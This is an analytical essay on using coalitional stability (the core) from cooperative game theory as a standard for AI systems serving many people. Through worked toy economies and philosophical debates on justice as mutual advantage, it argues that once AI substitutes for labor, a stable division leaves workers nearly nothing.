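# What coalitional stability protects when AI makes ordinary people's labor nearly worthless

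## The core, and why stability is proposed as a standard for AI that serves many people

Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies how people who gain by working together can divide the gain. One of its main tests is stability. A division is stable if no group of participants could do better by leaving and working on its own. Economists call the set of stable divisions the core. Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described the idea in 1881 under another name, and Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley gave it its present name in the 1950s.

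The test applies fairly directly to AI. If one very capable system acts for many people, someone has to decide how much it does for each of them, and people disagree about ethics too much to settle this by moral argument alone. One proposed way around that disagreement is to look for a stable arrangement, meaning one that no group has reason to leave.

### Coalitions and what they can get alone

A coalition is any group of the people involved, from one person to everyone. Economists write N for everyone, S for some coalition and v(S) for the worth of that coalition, which is the total it can secure "by its own efforts alone" (Aumann 1964, *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*). The simplest version of the theory assumes that payoffs are transferable, meaning that people can pass them to one another like money. A division is then a list of payments, one to each person, that adds up to v(N).

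An outside option is what a person or group can get by leaving the joint arrangement. With transferable payoffs, the outside option of S is v(S). A coalition blocks a division if its members could all do better by leaving, which is the case exactly when the division gives them less than v(S) in total. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can block. In symbols, with xᵢ for the payment to person i, a division is in the core if

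Σ xᵢ over everyone = v(N), and Σ xᵢ over S ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example. Three people, call them Ana, Ben and Cal, run a warehouse. Alone, Ana and Ben would each make 10 and Cal would make 4. Ana and Ben together would make 26, Cal with either of them would make 16, and all three make 36.

Equal shares of 12 leave everyone better off than they would be alone. But Ana and Ben receive 24 between them and could make 26 without Cal, so they block the division by leaving and taking 13 each. A division of 14 for Ana, 14 for Ben and 8 for Cal is in the core, because nobody would do better by leaving, alone or in a pair. Ana and Ben together receive 28 and could make only 26 on their own, while Cal and either of them receive 22 and could make only 16. Many other divisions are also in the core, with Cal's pay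 ranging from 4 to 10. The upper limit of 10 is the amount the other two would lose if he left.

A division can therefore be unstable even if everyone gets more than they would alone. John Nash's classic bargaining theory considers only these individual outside options. It selects the division that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get alone, which in the warehouse happens to be 14, 14 and 8. If Ana and Ben could make 30 without Cal instead of 26, Nash's rule would still select 14, 14 and 8, and the pair would block it. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) maximizes the same product but adds the outside options of coalitions as constraints. If Ana and Ben must get at least 30 together, the product is largest at 15, 15 and 6.

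Some games have no stable division. Suppose three people divide one unit by majority vote, so any two of them can take all of it. In a stable division, each pair would have to receive at least 1. Adding the three pairs' shares counts each person twice, so twice the total would have to be at least 3, but it is only 2. Under any division, then, some pair can gain by cutting out the third person.

Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found the exact condition for the core to contain at least one division. Their condition assumes that people can split their time among several coalitions, and that each coalition produces in proportion to the time its members give it. The core contains a division exactly when no such schedule produces more than v(N). In the voting game, everyone can give half their time to each of two pairs. The three pairs then produce half a unit each, or 1.5 in all, which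 is more than the v(N) of 1, so the core is empty. The warehouse team can produce at most 30 by splitting its time among smaller coalitions, which is less than the 36 it produces together, so its core contains at least one division.

### From games to AI

In the AI version of the test, N is everyone a shared system would serve. The AI target is what an AI acting on behalf of many people is meant to pursue, and a division is what that target gives each person. The worth v(S) is what group S could get by running its own AI with its own money, land and labor, and any of the chips, data centers and energy that AI runs on that it holds. A group blocks the shared target if its own system would serve all its members better.

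Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two parties, such as two nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful system jointly or a couple buying a household robot. He first asked which policies for the shared machine are efficient, meaning that no change would help one party without hurting the other. He proved that every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of what the two parties expect to get, each by its own beliefs. The result doesn't specify the weights, so a policy with all the weight on one nation can be efficient.

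In practice, the weights are limited by each party's ability to get a machine of its own. Critch argued that if sharing is not attractive enough, the parties will build competing machines, and the question of whose values the shared machine ought to serve will be moot because that machine will never exist. Between nations, that could mean an arms race, with less time for each side to make its system safe. This is probably the best practical argument for stability, because a target that fails the test gives some group a reason to build a rival. The argument applies only to groups that could build one, as Critch's parties (states, companies, people who can afford a robot) could.

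Yudkowsky (2004) raised this worry before Critch's paper did. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, partly to avoid giving people today a motive to fight over how the AI starts out. Yudkowsky imagined asking rival programmers what to build, on the condition that none could advise him to hand the world to themselves, and he expected them to advise including everyone. Bargaining power plays no part in that exercise, whereas it decides everything in the core, where a group's claim is what it could get alone. Yudkowsky did not claim to know whether careful rival projects would still find something to fight over.

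The core is attractive partly because it requires little moral agreement. Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare and egalitarians look to the worst off, and both have to compare one person's welfare with another's. The core compares what people get under the arrangement with what they could get outside it. The transferable-utility version assumes a common unit of payment, but Aumann's definition for markets uses only each trader's own ranking of outcomes. The test covers groups of every size, so it protects any individual or minority that would do better on its own. The core is related to theories that ground justice in mutual advantage.

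Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, applied a version of the test to machine learning. In federated learning, several organizations train one model together without handing over their data. Their example has three members, one with data so poor that no model fits it well. Model A gives the two members with good data a small error and the third a huge one. Model B multiplies the error of the first two by ten and cuts the third's by a tenth. A rule that minimizes average error picks Model B, and so does a rule that helps the worst-off member, because the third member's error is far larger than the others'. Stability favors Model A, because under Model B the two members with good data would do far better by training a model without the third.

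The version they use is milder than the standard core. A group can block the shared model only if its alternative is still better after multiplying the alternative's value by the group's share of the membership. A group with half the members, for example, must at least double what its members get. Their setup needs some such discount because a departing group may choose any model it likes, so without one a single member could block everything except its own favorite. But the discount also makes a group's claim depend on how many members it has, not on what they bring. This differs from v(S), in which a group that leaves takes only its own resources.

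Compromises that look reasonable can fail the ordinary stability test. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studied compromises among agents who have different values and cannot communicate. He considered stability an important requirement because agents who could do better in a smaller group would plausibly form one. In one of his examples, Nash's rule gives three parties 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The first two can get 5 each by cooperating without the third, who has little to offer them. Payoffs of 5, 5 and 3 would be stable, but the third party would get 3 even without an agreement.

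Treutlein also found that whether a stable outcome exists can depend on what the outsiders do after a group leaves. He studied games in which each party's payoff is the sum of what every party contributes to it. If a departing group expects the outsiders to respond in the worst way for it, short of wasteful threats, a stable outcome always exists. If it expects each outsider to pursue its own ends, there may be none. In his example, three parties acting separately get 5, 5 and 15. When the first two cooperate, they get 8 each, and the third, which had been benefiting from their separate projects, drops to 5. The third party insists on 15 and the first two insist on 8 each, but no joint plan gives all three what they demand. So v(S) for a group with its own AI is partly a guess about how everyone else would react.

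### What happens in a large economy

With only two people, the core often rules out few ways of dividing what they make. Suppose an owner has a machine, a worker has labor, and together they make 100, while neither makes anything alone. Every split of the 100 is in the core. Edgeworth discovered that competition narrows this range.

Now suppose there is a second owner and a second worker, identical to the first pair. Output is 100 times the square root of the product of machines and workers, so each extra worker on one machine adds less than the one before. Two owners and two workers make 200. If the workers earn 30 each and the owners keep 70 each, one owner and both workers receive 130 between them, but they could make about 141 on their own. They can leave the other owner with an idle machine and share the extra 11. That owner can prevent this only by accepting less so that the workers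 get more. If workers earn too much, both owners leave with one worker.

As the number of participants grows, groups can form that are only slightly out of balance, and even small departures from market pay give one of these groups a reason to leave.

| Owners and workers (number of each) | Lowest pay per worker in the core | Highest pay per worker in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 41.4 | 58.6 |
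| 3 | 44.9 | 55.1 |
| 10 | 48.7 | 51.3 |
| 100 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

The range narrows toward 50, the competitive wage here, which is what one more worker adds to output when there are many of both. In general, as an economy grows, its core shrinks to the competitive market outcomes, a result called core convergence. Edgeworth argued for it in a market with two goods and two types of trader. Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved it in 1963 for any number of goods and any fixed number of types, with the economy growing by equal numbers of each type. Aumann then studied a market without fixed types, where there are as many traders as points on a line and they may all differ. In that market, the core and the set of market outcomes are the same.

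A designer who adopts stability as the standard for an arrangement covering all of humanity needs at least one outcome that meets it, and the voting game shows that there might be none. Markets look reassuring in this respect, because every competitive outcome is in the core. *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* (Debreu, 1975) called this fact "mathematically trivial but economically important". At market prices, anything that people would prefer to what they get in a competitive outcome costs more than they can afford. A coalition that made all its members better off would therefore need goods worth more than everything they brought to the market. Competitive outcomes exist under standard assumptions, chiefly that demand responds smoothly to prices and that people always want more.

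The prediction is also precise. With billions of people, the core shrinks close to the set of market outcomes, and Debreu reports that almost every economy has only a finite number of those. The designer would not have to choose the weights in Critch's sum by moral judgment, because the resources people bring and the competition among them would nearly determine those weights.

Aumann warned that his result does not apply when some participants are large enough to matter individually, and gave General Motors as an example. That exception could be important for AI if a few firms own most of the computing power.

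But even with perfect competition, the market pays people for what they own. In Debreu's account of an economy with production, people live on what they can sell, including their labor, and on their shares of firms' profits. The worker's 50 in the table is what labor adds to output when machines cannot run without it. What does a stable division give most people if they own little except their labor and AI can do the work instead?

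## What the core gives people whose departure costs others little

In a stable division, no person or group can receive more than the amount by which total output would fall if they left. The proof starts by adding up what the members of any group S receive.

1. No coalition blocks the division, so S receives at least v(S), and everyone outside S receives at least v(N without S).
2. All the payments add up to v(N), so S receives at most v(N) − v(N without S).

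The first bound is the protection that makes stability attractive. The second limits what S can receive to its marginal contribution, v(N) − v(N without S). If S received more, the others would get less than they could make by themselves, so they would do better by leaving. If AI can do nearly all of a group's work, the group's marginal contribution is close to nothing. Stability then guarantees them very little and also rules out giving them more. A designer who requires stability can't make up for this with a generous AI target, at least if leaving is free and people care only about their own share.

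The limit depends on what the others could do instead, so it can fall for people whose own work is as good as ever. *Biform Games* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 2004) gives a business example. A supplier can provide a part to only one of two firms, at a cost of $1. Customers would pay $9 for the first firm's product and $3 for the second's. Supplying the first firm creates $8 of value, and without that firm the others could create only $2, so the first firm can get at most $6. If the supplier spends $1 to put its own brand on the second firm's product, customers would pay $7 for that product. The first firm still makes the better product, but it can now get at most $2. The branding creates no value, but it pays off for the supplier because it makes the first firm easier to replace. The paper's real case is Intel, which paid part of computer makers' advertising costs if they used its logo.

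### An economy of a thousand people

Suppose 100 owners have one machine each and 900 workers have only their labor. Output is 10 times the square root of (machines times workers), which comes to 3,000.

If one worker left, output would fall by about 1.67. If one owner left with a machine, it would fall by about 15.04. These amounts are the most a worker or an owner can get in the core. The limits for all thousand people add up to about 3,004, and there is 3,000 to divide, so in a stable division almost everyone gets almost exactly their limit. Brandenburger and Stuart prove that if the individual limits add up to exactly v(N) and the core contains any division, it contains only the one that pays everyone their limit. Here the core allows a very narrow range, from 1.666 to 1.667 per worker. As the economy grows, the payoffs approach 1.67 for a worker and 15 for an owner, which gives each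 side half of the output.

Now suppose AI learns to do every job in this economy. The owners scrap their machines and install 10,000 units of compute, 100 units each. Output becomes 10 × (compute + 0.1 × workers), so one unit of compute does the work of ten people. Total output rises to 100,900.

If every coalition can use the new formula, a worker alone makes 1 and an owner alone makes 1,000. Output falls by 1 if a worker leaves and by 1,000 if an owner leaves. The lower and upper bounds are therefore equal for everyone, so the core contains only one division, which gives each worker 1 and each owner 1,000. Even if workers could produce nothing without an owner, owners would compete for them until each worker earned 1.

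| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 3,000 | 100,900 |
| Pay per worker in the core | about 1.67 | 1 |
| Pay per owner in the core | about 15 | 1,000 |
| Workers' share of output | 50% | 0.9% |
| What all workers can make alone | 0 | 900 |
| What all owners can make alone | 0 | 100,000 |
| Output lost if all workers leave | 3,000 | 900 |

Output has grown more than thirtyfold, while workers' pay has fallen by 40 percent. Suppose the AI target gave each worker 10. That would take 9,000, or about 9 percent of output, and leave the owners 91,900, about thirty times everything the old economy produced. The owners would block this because they can make 100,000 without the workers. They wouldn't even have to organize, because each of them would receive 919 and could make 1,000 by leaving alone. They would also block giving workers their old pay of 1.67, which would take only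 1.5 percent of output but leave the owners with 99,400.

### Why the gains from cooperation disappear

Before AI, labor and machines were complements, so each was worth more when there was more of the other. Neither owners nor workers could produce anything alone, so the whole 3,000 was a gain from cooperation, and the two sides had something to bargain over. After AI, labor and compute are substitutes. The owners make 100,000 without the workers, the workers make 900 without the owners, and together they make 100,900. The game is now additive, which means that any coalition makes exactly the sum of what its members would make separately, and cooperation yields no surplus.

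Stability guarantees workers as a group at least what they could make on their own, which has risen from nothing before AI to 900 now. Their pay still fell because the upper limit on it dropped from 3,000 to 900 for the group, and from 1.67 to 1 for each worker.

A worker's pay also no longer depends on how rich the economy is. One person does the work of a tenth of a unit of compute, which produces an output of 1. If the owners had a million units of compute instead of 10,000, output would be about 10 million and a worker would still get 1. The formula is extreme, but Restrepo (2025) derives a formula of the same additive kind for the long run in a growth model where AI can do all economically valuable work.

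After AI, the Shapley value, the best-known alternative to the core in cooperative game theory, gives workers no more than the core does. It gives each person their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which people could join. A worker adds 1 and an owner adds 1,000 whenever they join, so those are the amounts they receive.

*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* offers another way to see this.

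That 2025 paper cites a result of the economist John Harsanyi that the Shapley value splits equally within each group whatever the group makes beyond what its members and smaller subgroups account for. In the warehouse with Ana, Ben and Cal, Ana and Ben make 6 more as a pair than they would separately, so each gets 3 of that. Cal and either of them make 2 more as a pair, and the full team adds another 2, all split the same way. Adding these shares to what each would make alone gives Ana and Ben 14.67 each and Cal 6.67. In the economy after AI, no group makes anything beyond what its members would make separately, so all thousand people get only what they could make alone.

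Another alternative is the nucleolus, the division that first maximizes the worst-treated coalition's margin over its outside option, then the next worst-treated coalition's, and so on. According to *Path coalitional games* (2011), the nucleolus is in the core whenever the core contains any division. After AI, the core contains only one division, which must therefore be the nucleolus.

The core and the Shapley value don't usually agree in this way. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, studied a market in which each person has a left or a right glove and a pair sells for $1. With seven left gloves and eight right ones, the owners of right gloves get nothing in the core, because there is one right glove too many and they undercut one another. The Shapley value gives them about 34 cents each, because in many orders of joining, the owner of a right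 glove completes a pair. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, suggest that core payments may better reflect a participant's "market value", and the market value of a glove in oversupply is zero. The Shapley value can therefore help people who are redundant overall but useful to some smaller group. After AI, the workers in the example are not useful to any group, since no group produces more with them than without them.

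The Shapley value also does little for workers in the economy before AI, where the two sides do need each other. In economies with many small participants, it averages what a person adds to groups of every size, all with the same mix of people as the whole economy. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, so with nine workers to every machine, one more worker adds about 1.67 to a large group of any size, and the average is again 1.67.

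The two rules differ more if one person owns everything, as in Shapley's example of a landlord with a field and peasants who have no land. If a single owner had all 100 machines before AI, Shapley's formula would give that owner about 2,000 of the 3,000, and each worker about 1.11. The core would allow anything from 0 to 1.67 per worker, because no rival owner could make an underpaid worker a better offer. Competition among owners was worth a lot to workers before AI, but it no longer affects their pay after AI, since they get 1 whether one person owns the compute or a hundred do.

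### What workers can withhold together

In the old economy, 899 workers could produce nearly as much as 900, but without any workers output would have been zero. If the workers had bargained as one bloc and the owners as another, any split of the 3,000 would have been stable, including one that gave workers 2,900. The core gave them only 1,500 because under it owners can make deals with some workers and leave out the rest. Workers' leverage came from their power to withhold the whole output, which they could use only by acting together.

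After AI, they can withhold 900. A bloc of all 900 workers could get exactly 900, which is what its members get without organizing.

Owners can also gain by withholding only part of a resource. Shapley noted that in the glove market with one right glove too many, the owners of right gloves could have two of their group withdraw, leaving too many left gloves and making the remaining right gloves valuable. One fewer pair would be made, but Shapley thought the threat was credible enough that it might well raise the price. In the thousand-person economy before AI, if half the workers had withdrawn, market pay for the other half would have risen from 1.67 to 2.36, although workers as a whole would have earned less. After AI, if half withdraw, the rest still get 1.

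Osborne's *Capitalist-Worker Conflict and Involuntary Unemployment* analyzes a model in which an employer first decides how many workers to hire and then bargains with them over pay. An employer who hires everyone available is in a weak position, because nobody is left to break a strike, so he chooses to leave some people unemployed. Owners of compute in the additive economy don't need such a reserve, because their own output doesn't depend on workers.

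### Which results need perfect substitution

In the example, labor and compute are perfect substitutes, which may never be true in real economies. The essay *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that labor's share of income falls to basically zero only under either of two special conditions, one of which is perfect substitution. So it matters which of the results above would still hold if labor were merely cheap.

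The bounds still hold because their proof does not depend on how people produce things. If the owners could make 97 percent of total output without the workers, the workers together could get at most 3 percent in any stable division.

The claim that economic growth does nothing for workers depends on perfect substitution. Suppose instead that people and AI do some things better together, and that this adds the square root of (compute times workers) to output. Output rises by 3,000 to 103,900, while the owners can still make 100,000 alone and the workers 900. In the large-economy limit, a worker gets 2.67 and an owner 1,015. The owners would still block giving each worker 10, because it would leave them with less than 100,000. But if compute grows tenfold, a worker's pay rises to 6.27, whereas in the additive economy it would stay at 1. Workers' share of output still falls, from 2.3 percent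 to about 0.6 percent.

With these gains from cooperation, workers can again get more by organizing. At the original amount of compute, they get 2,400 in total if they deal with owners separately. As a bloc they could get up to 3,900, because output would fall by that much if they all left.

However, pay can be low even when AI can't do everything. Suppose each owner's compute runs at half capacity unless one worker supervises it, any worker can do this job, and a worker who isn't supervising makes 1 as before. With 100 supervisors, the compute produces 100,000 and the other 800 workers produce 800. If all the workers left, output would fall from 100,800 to 50,000, so together they can withhold about half of it. But if any one worker leaves, output falls by only 1, because someone else can take over the supervising. Every worker, supervisors included, therefore gets 1 in the core, as in the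 additive economy. The workers have far more collective leverage than in that economy, but it is hard to use, since as many as 800 of the 900 could leave without reducing what everyone else produces.

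## The case for keeping stability as the standard

In the thousand-person economy after AI, a stable target gives each worker 1 out of a total output of 100,900. Someone can dislike that result and still think a designer should keep stability as the standard. On this view, workers will receive only what the owners choose to keep providing, and a target that assigns them more will either fail or have to be forced on people who can resist.

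### What an unstable promise is worth

A target that promised each worker 10 would give each owner 81 less than they could make by leaving. If leaving is free, the owners leave, and the workers go back to making 1 each on their own. The promise holds only if leaving would cost each owner at least 81, for example because a rival system is expensive to build. More generally, workers as a group can get at most their marginal contribution plus whatever it would cost the owners to leave, if the arrangement is to be stable. A designer who wants to protect workers therefore has to find or create such a cost, not just set a generous target.

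This shows that an unstable promise is useless, but not that it is harmful. In the additive economy, workers get 1 under a stable target and still get 1 if the owners leave, so they risk nothing by asking for 10. They do risk something if people and AI still do some things better together. If that cooperation adds 3,000 to output, a worker gets about 2.67 under a stable target but only 1 if the owners leave.

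The danger of conflict, such as an arms race between the rival builders Critch described, is a better reason for caution, because it could leave workers with even less than 1. Treutlein points out that when an agreement among everyone is unstable, the participants will find it hard to work out which smaller groups to form. Powerful groups have reason to build up their strength in the meantime.

The owners would suffer from a race too, but each would bear only a small share of the harm. Suppose one owner's departure makes a dangerous race slightly more likely, at an expected cost of 500 to everyone combined. If people bear that cost in proportion to their incomes, the departing owner's share is about 5, and leaving still brings that owner a gain of 81. Every owner could reason this way and leave, even though the total harm from each departure is about six times the owner's gain.

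Fear of conflict can also support a more generous target. If the owners expected to lose at least 81 each by breaking away, they would accept giving every worker 10. So the argument for modest promises is most convincing if the owners could win a conflict with small losses, or wrongly believe that they could. The argument also leaves out conflict started by the workers. Nine hundred workers who together get 0.9 percent of output may well want to disrupt the arrangement, and the figures so far include what they can produce but not what they can damage.

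Stability is also attractive because it requires little moral agreement. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, quoted in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022), similarly saw a great advantage in one theory of justice's "weak and therefore widely appealing assumptions" about what people believe and what motivates them.

### Hume, Buchanan and Gauthier on the weak

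That theory is justice as mutual advantage, which holds that the rules of justice are those that self-interested people would accept because each gains when everyone follows them. Its main proponents disagree about what happens to people from whom nobody gains.

David Hume argued in *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, that justice exists only because it is useful. To support this, he imagined circumstances in which it would have no use, such as an abundance so great that everyone had everything they wanted without working. AI might produce enough for that, but Hume's case requires everyone to have the goods, and in the example 100 people own nearly all of them.

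In another of Hume's cases, humans live among creatures who are rational but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humans would be "bound by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures" but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could have no property.

Hume's test for whether we owe creatures justice is whether they can resist, not whether they are productive. Workers whose labor has lost its value can still pass it if they can make trouble for the owners. Hume also knew that the strong can misjudge who is weak. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of the Americas as too weak to resist, and had thrown off the restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them.

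The economist Robert Sugden (2021), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's vulnerability objection*, argues that Hume's view is less harsh than it sounds. Sugden relies mainly on the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, where justice covers only property, its transfer by consent, and promises. Duties of humanity are separate but can bind just as strictly. Hume wrote there that a rich man has a moral obligation to share his surplus with people in need. In his time, the law required every British parish to support its destitute from local property taxes. On this reading, a Humean could say that the owners of compute ought to support the workers, as a duty of humanity rather than justice.

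Such a duty could make a generous target stable if the owners felt it strongly enough. An owner willing to give up 81 of 1,000 for the workers has no reason to block a target that pays them 10 each. But the workers would depend on the owners' feelings. Eriksson (2024) objects in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* (Swedish for "justice as mutual advantage") that people who must appeal to goodwill are in a much weaker position than people who can claim a share as a matter of justice, and that goodwill is seldom enough to give everyone who depends on it a decent life.

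The American economist James Buchanan began *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) with people in anarchy, where each person holds whatever they can produce, seize and defend. The economics website Econlib summarizes this "natural distribution" as the starting point for a contract in which everyone agrees to stop preying on the others. In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan declined to assume that the parties are equals, because he wanted to show that legal rights would emerge even among people who differ greatly. *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory* (Lemieux, 2014) highlights a passage in which Buchanan says that some people may have to hand over goods before any agreement on property is possible.

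Such payments go to people who could do better without the contract if they weren't paid. Suppose a farmer in anarchy harvests 8 sacks of grain, because he spends part of his time on guard, and a raider takes 3 of them. In peacetime the farmer would harvest 12. The raider will agree to peace for anything above 3 sacks, and the farmer will pay anything below 7. A neighbor who is too weak to raid gets nothing from the contract, even if he is hungry.

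Very unequal parties can reach terrible agreements on this basis. *Exchanges with and without the sword* says that Buchanan's approach treats slavery as a bilateral agreement between such parties, which apparently implies that abolition required the slaveowners' consent. The paper proposes adding a right of exit. The core already includes this right, since any group, even a single worker, may leave. No stable division can therefore give a worker less than he could make alone, which is 1 in the economy after AI.

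The philosopher David Gauthier was the most explicit of the three. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) derives moral constraints from what rational people would accept in a bargain for mutual benefit. In a passage quoted by Sugden, Gauthier concedes that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Peter Vallentyne, another philosopher, says this is because they offer able-bodied adults nothing that those adults can't get unilaterally. In the terms used here, their marginal contribution is zero. Gauthier kept the theory despite its conflict with ordinary moral intuitions, asking what weight such intuitions could have if morality is to be part of rational choice.

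According to *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice* (Cai 2018), Gauthier proposed dividing the gains from cooperation among those who do take part so that everyone makes an equal proportional sacrifice. If owners and workers bargained as two parties over the 3,000 that cooperation adds in the mixed economy, each side would give up half of it. Workers would get 2.67 each, the same as in the core. In the additive economy there are no gains to divide, so workers would get 1 each.

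Vanderschraaf criticized Gauthier for starting the bargain from property rights, because he thought the bargain should itself produce them as part of its outcome. The criticism also applies to the claim that stability requires no contested moral premise. The owners can make 100,000 alone only if they may take all their compute with them. Whether they may do so depends on a withdrawal rule, an assumption about which assets a departing coalition may take, and people with very different moral views will not all choose the same rule.

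### Vanderschraaf's reply to the vulnerability objection

Many philosophers think that Gauthier's conclusion discredits the theory. Their vulnerability objection is that if justice requires anything, it requires that nobody starve because they are ill or disabled. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, defines the vulnerable as people who need to take more from the common product to live than they contribute to it. If a person needs more than 1 to live in the economy after AI, all 900 workers are vulnerable in this sense.

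The objection is hard to dismiss because the intuition behind mutual advantage isn't cruel. In her 2024 article, Eriksson imagines five people who grow tomatoes together. An outsider can ask them for tomatoes but can't complain of injustice if they refuse. That seems right if the outsider chose not to help, less right if the outsider wanted to help but couldn't, and least right if the outsider has no other way to survive. Workers replaced by AI could be in that last position.

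Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replied that the objection relies on a separate assumption, the Contribution Requirement, under which only contributors receive a share. He developed the reply in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019). In a system of mutual advantage, people with partly conflicting interests all do better when they follow the rules than when nobody does. They can expect to keep the others' cooperation if they comply and lose it if they don't. These conditions determine how people who refuse to contribute are treated, but leave open the treatment of people who can't. Vanderschraaf argued that a society can include those who can't contribute and still satisfy the conditions.

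His example is the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game. Each round randomly pairs a provider, who produces a good, with a recipient. An active recipient can accept the provider's offer or destroy the good by rejecting it. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider decides how much to give. Ordinary members take all these roles at different times, but some people may be inactive throughout.

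Members follow a rule that depends on each person's record. Everyone starts out innocent, and a provider who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept offers from innocent providers and reject every offer from a guilty one, however generous. Someone who is always inactive never makes an offer, so they stay innocent for life, and any provider who gives them less than half becomes guilty.

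To see why ordinary members might like this rule, suppose that a share s of a good is worth √s to whoever gets it. Half a good is worth 0.71 and a whole one 1, so two people with half each get more value in total than one person with everything. Suppose also that 100 people out of 1,000 are permanently inactive. The other 900 are providers about 56 percent of the time and split the rest of their time equally between being active and inactive recipients.

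| What providers do | Average value per round to an ordinary member | Average value per round to a permanent recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | at most 0.56 | 0 |
| Share only with active recipients | 0.65 | 0 |
| Share with everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share with everyone except permanent recipients | 0.74 | 0 |

Sharing with everyone beats the first two policies because it works as insurance. Ordinary members give up part of a good when they have plenty and receive part of one when they would otherwise have nothing. The threat of punishment makes them keep to the rule. A provider who keeps a whole good gains 0.29 once, but from then on averages about 0.33 a round instead of 0.71. Cheating leaves the provider worse off if, after each round, the chance of another is above about 44 percent.

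### Why contributors might still exclude the vulnerable

The last row of the table illustrates Eriksson's main objection. Ordinary members do better still if they share with one another and leave out the permanent recipients, since the same goods then go to fewer people. Vanderschraaf showed that self-interested people could uphold a rule that protects everyone. But with suitable punishments they could uphold almost any rule, and Eriksson sees no reason for them to punish one another for neglecting people who will never give anything back. She argues that if Vanderschraaf drops the Contribution Requirement because the results would otherwise be unjust, he is relying on a moral premise of the kind he criticized in Gauthier.

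Defenders of the core face a greater difficulty, because the core also requires that no group gain by leaving, while Vanderschraaf's game shows only that no single person gains by breaking the rule. The 900 ordinary members would get 0.74 instead of 0.71 by forming their own society, so they would block the arrangement that protects the other 100. Eriksson's 2024 article argues that in real societies, too, whether productive people would stay in a system that supports net recipients depends on how easily they could form a group without those recipients. Citizens of a state can't separate as easily as tomato growers can find another plot.

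Van Schoelandt defends mutual advantage theories against three claims: that they can't protect the vulnerable, that they don't guarantee protection, and that they probably won't provide it. One working example is enough to answer the first claim, and Vanderschraaf has one. On the second, Van Schoelandt accepts that no guarantee is possible but replies that this is too much to demand of a conception of justice. He treats the third as a question for research into what makes inclusion more or less likely.

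People can also be protected for the wrong reason. Van Schoelandt notes that someone might object to the theory even if the vulnerable received material support, because they might receive it by accident or because contributors owe it to one another. In Vanderschraaf's game, a provider shares with a permanent recipient to keep a good record with other members. If those members stopped caring about the record, the recipient would have no claim of their own to support.

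Sugden is less troubled by this, though he agrees that the relationship between contributors and permanent recipients is not mutually advantageous. Two people would never start such an arrangement if only one of them could help the other. But once contributors have set up an insurance scheme for themselves, he thinks it is a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". They take that step out of humanity, and self-interest then keeps the scheme going, so he sees no need to call it justice as well.

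### When most people are always recipients

If AI replaces most labor, the game's providers and recipients no longer overlap. Owners of compute receive income whether they are well or ill, so they are always providers, and workers are always recipients. An owner gets 0.71 in every round by sharing and 1 by keeping everything. Eriksson discusses the related case of a member who, as a provider, only meets inactive recipients. Vanderschraaf found that a rule of sharing with everyone still benefits such a member if that member is inactive more than 29.29 percent of the time. The square-root values in the table give the same figure if the member is a provider the rest of the time. Owners of compute would rarely, if ever, be inactive that much of the time.

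The punishments also fail. One punishment is to give a guilty person nothing when it is their turn to receive, but an owner never has such a turn. Another is for active recipients to destroy a guilty provider's goods, but workers with no control over production can't do that. So an owner who stops sharing loses nothing. Eriksson granted that self-interested people could keep up the sharing and asked why they would choose it, but under these conditions they could not keep it up.

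Sugden based his simpler version of the game on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for a colleague who was sick or injured. In each period one member falls sick, and all the others contribute if that person is in good standing. In the revised version, some members can never contribute but always count as being in good standing. Sugden says the scheme works if there are not too many of these permanent recipients.

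If 100 of the scheme's 1,000 members can't contribute and all are equally likely to fall sick, the scheme is worthwhile for the others as long as a contribution is worth at least 1.11 times as much to a sick contributor as to the giver. If 900 can't contribute, it must be worth about 10 times as much. A seriously ill worker might well value help that highly, but an owner with an income of 1,000 probably wouldn't. If owners also need help only a tenth as often as workers, the required ratio rises to about 92.

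Eriksson considers two practical reasons why contributors might include everyone anyway, and neither fits this case. The first is that contributors might be unable to tell who the permanent recipients are, but ownership records would show who holds compute. The second is that sorting people might cost more than it saves. She thinks this is plausible only when there are few non-contributors, and here they are nine-tenths of the population.

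Insurance would appeal more to people who did not yet know whether they would become owners. Suppose each of a thousand people has a one in ten chance of becoming an owner with an income of 1,000, otherwise gets 1, and values income by its square root. Each would value that gamble the same as a guaranteed income of about 17, while an equal division would give everyone about 101. All of them would vote for generous sharing out of self-interest. But those who became owners would have to keep paying once they knew the outcome, when each could do better by leaving. Many of the people and firms that hold chips today also have a fairly good idea of where they will end up.

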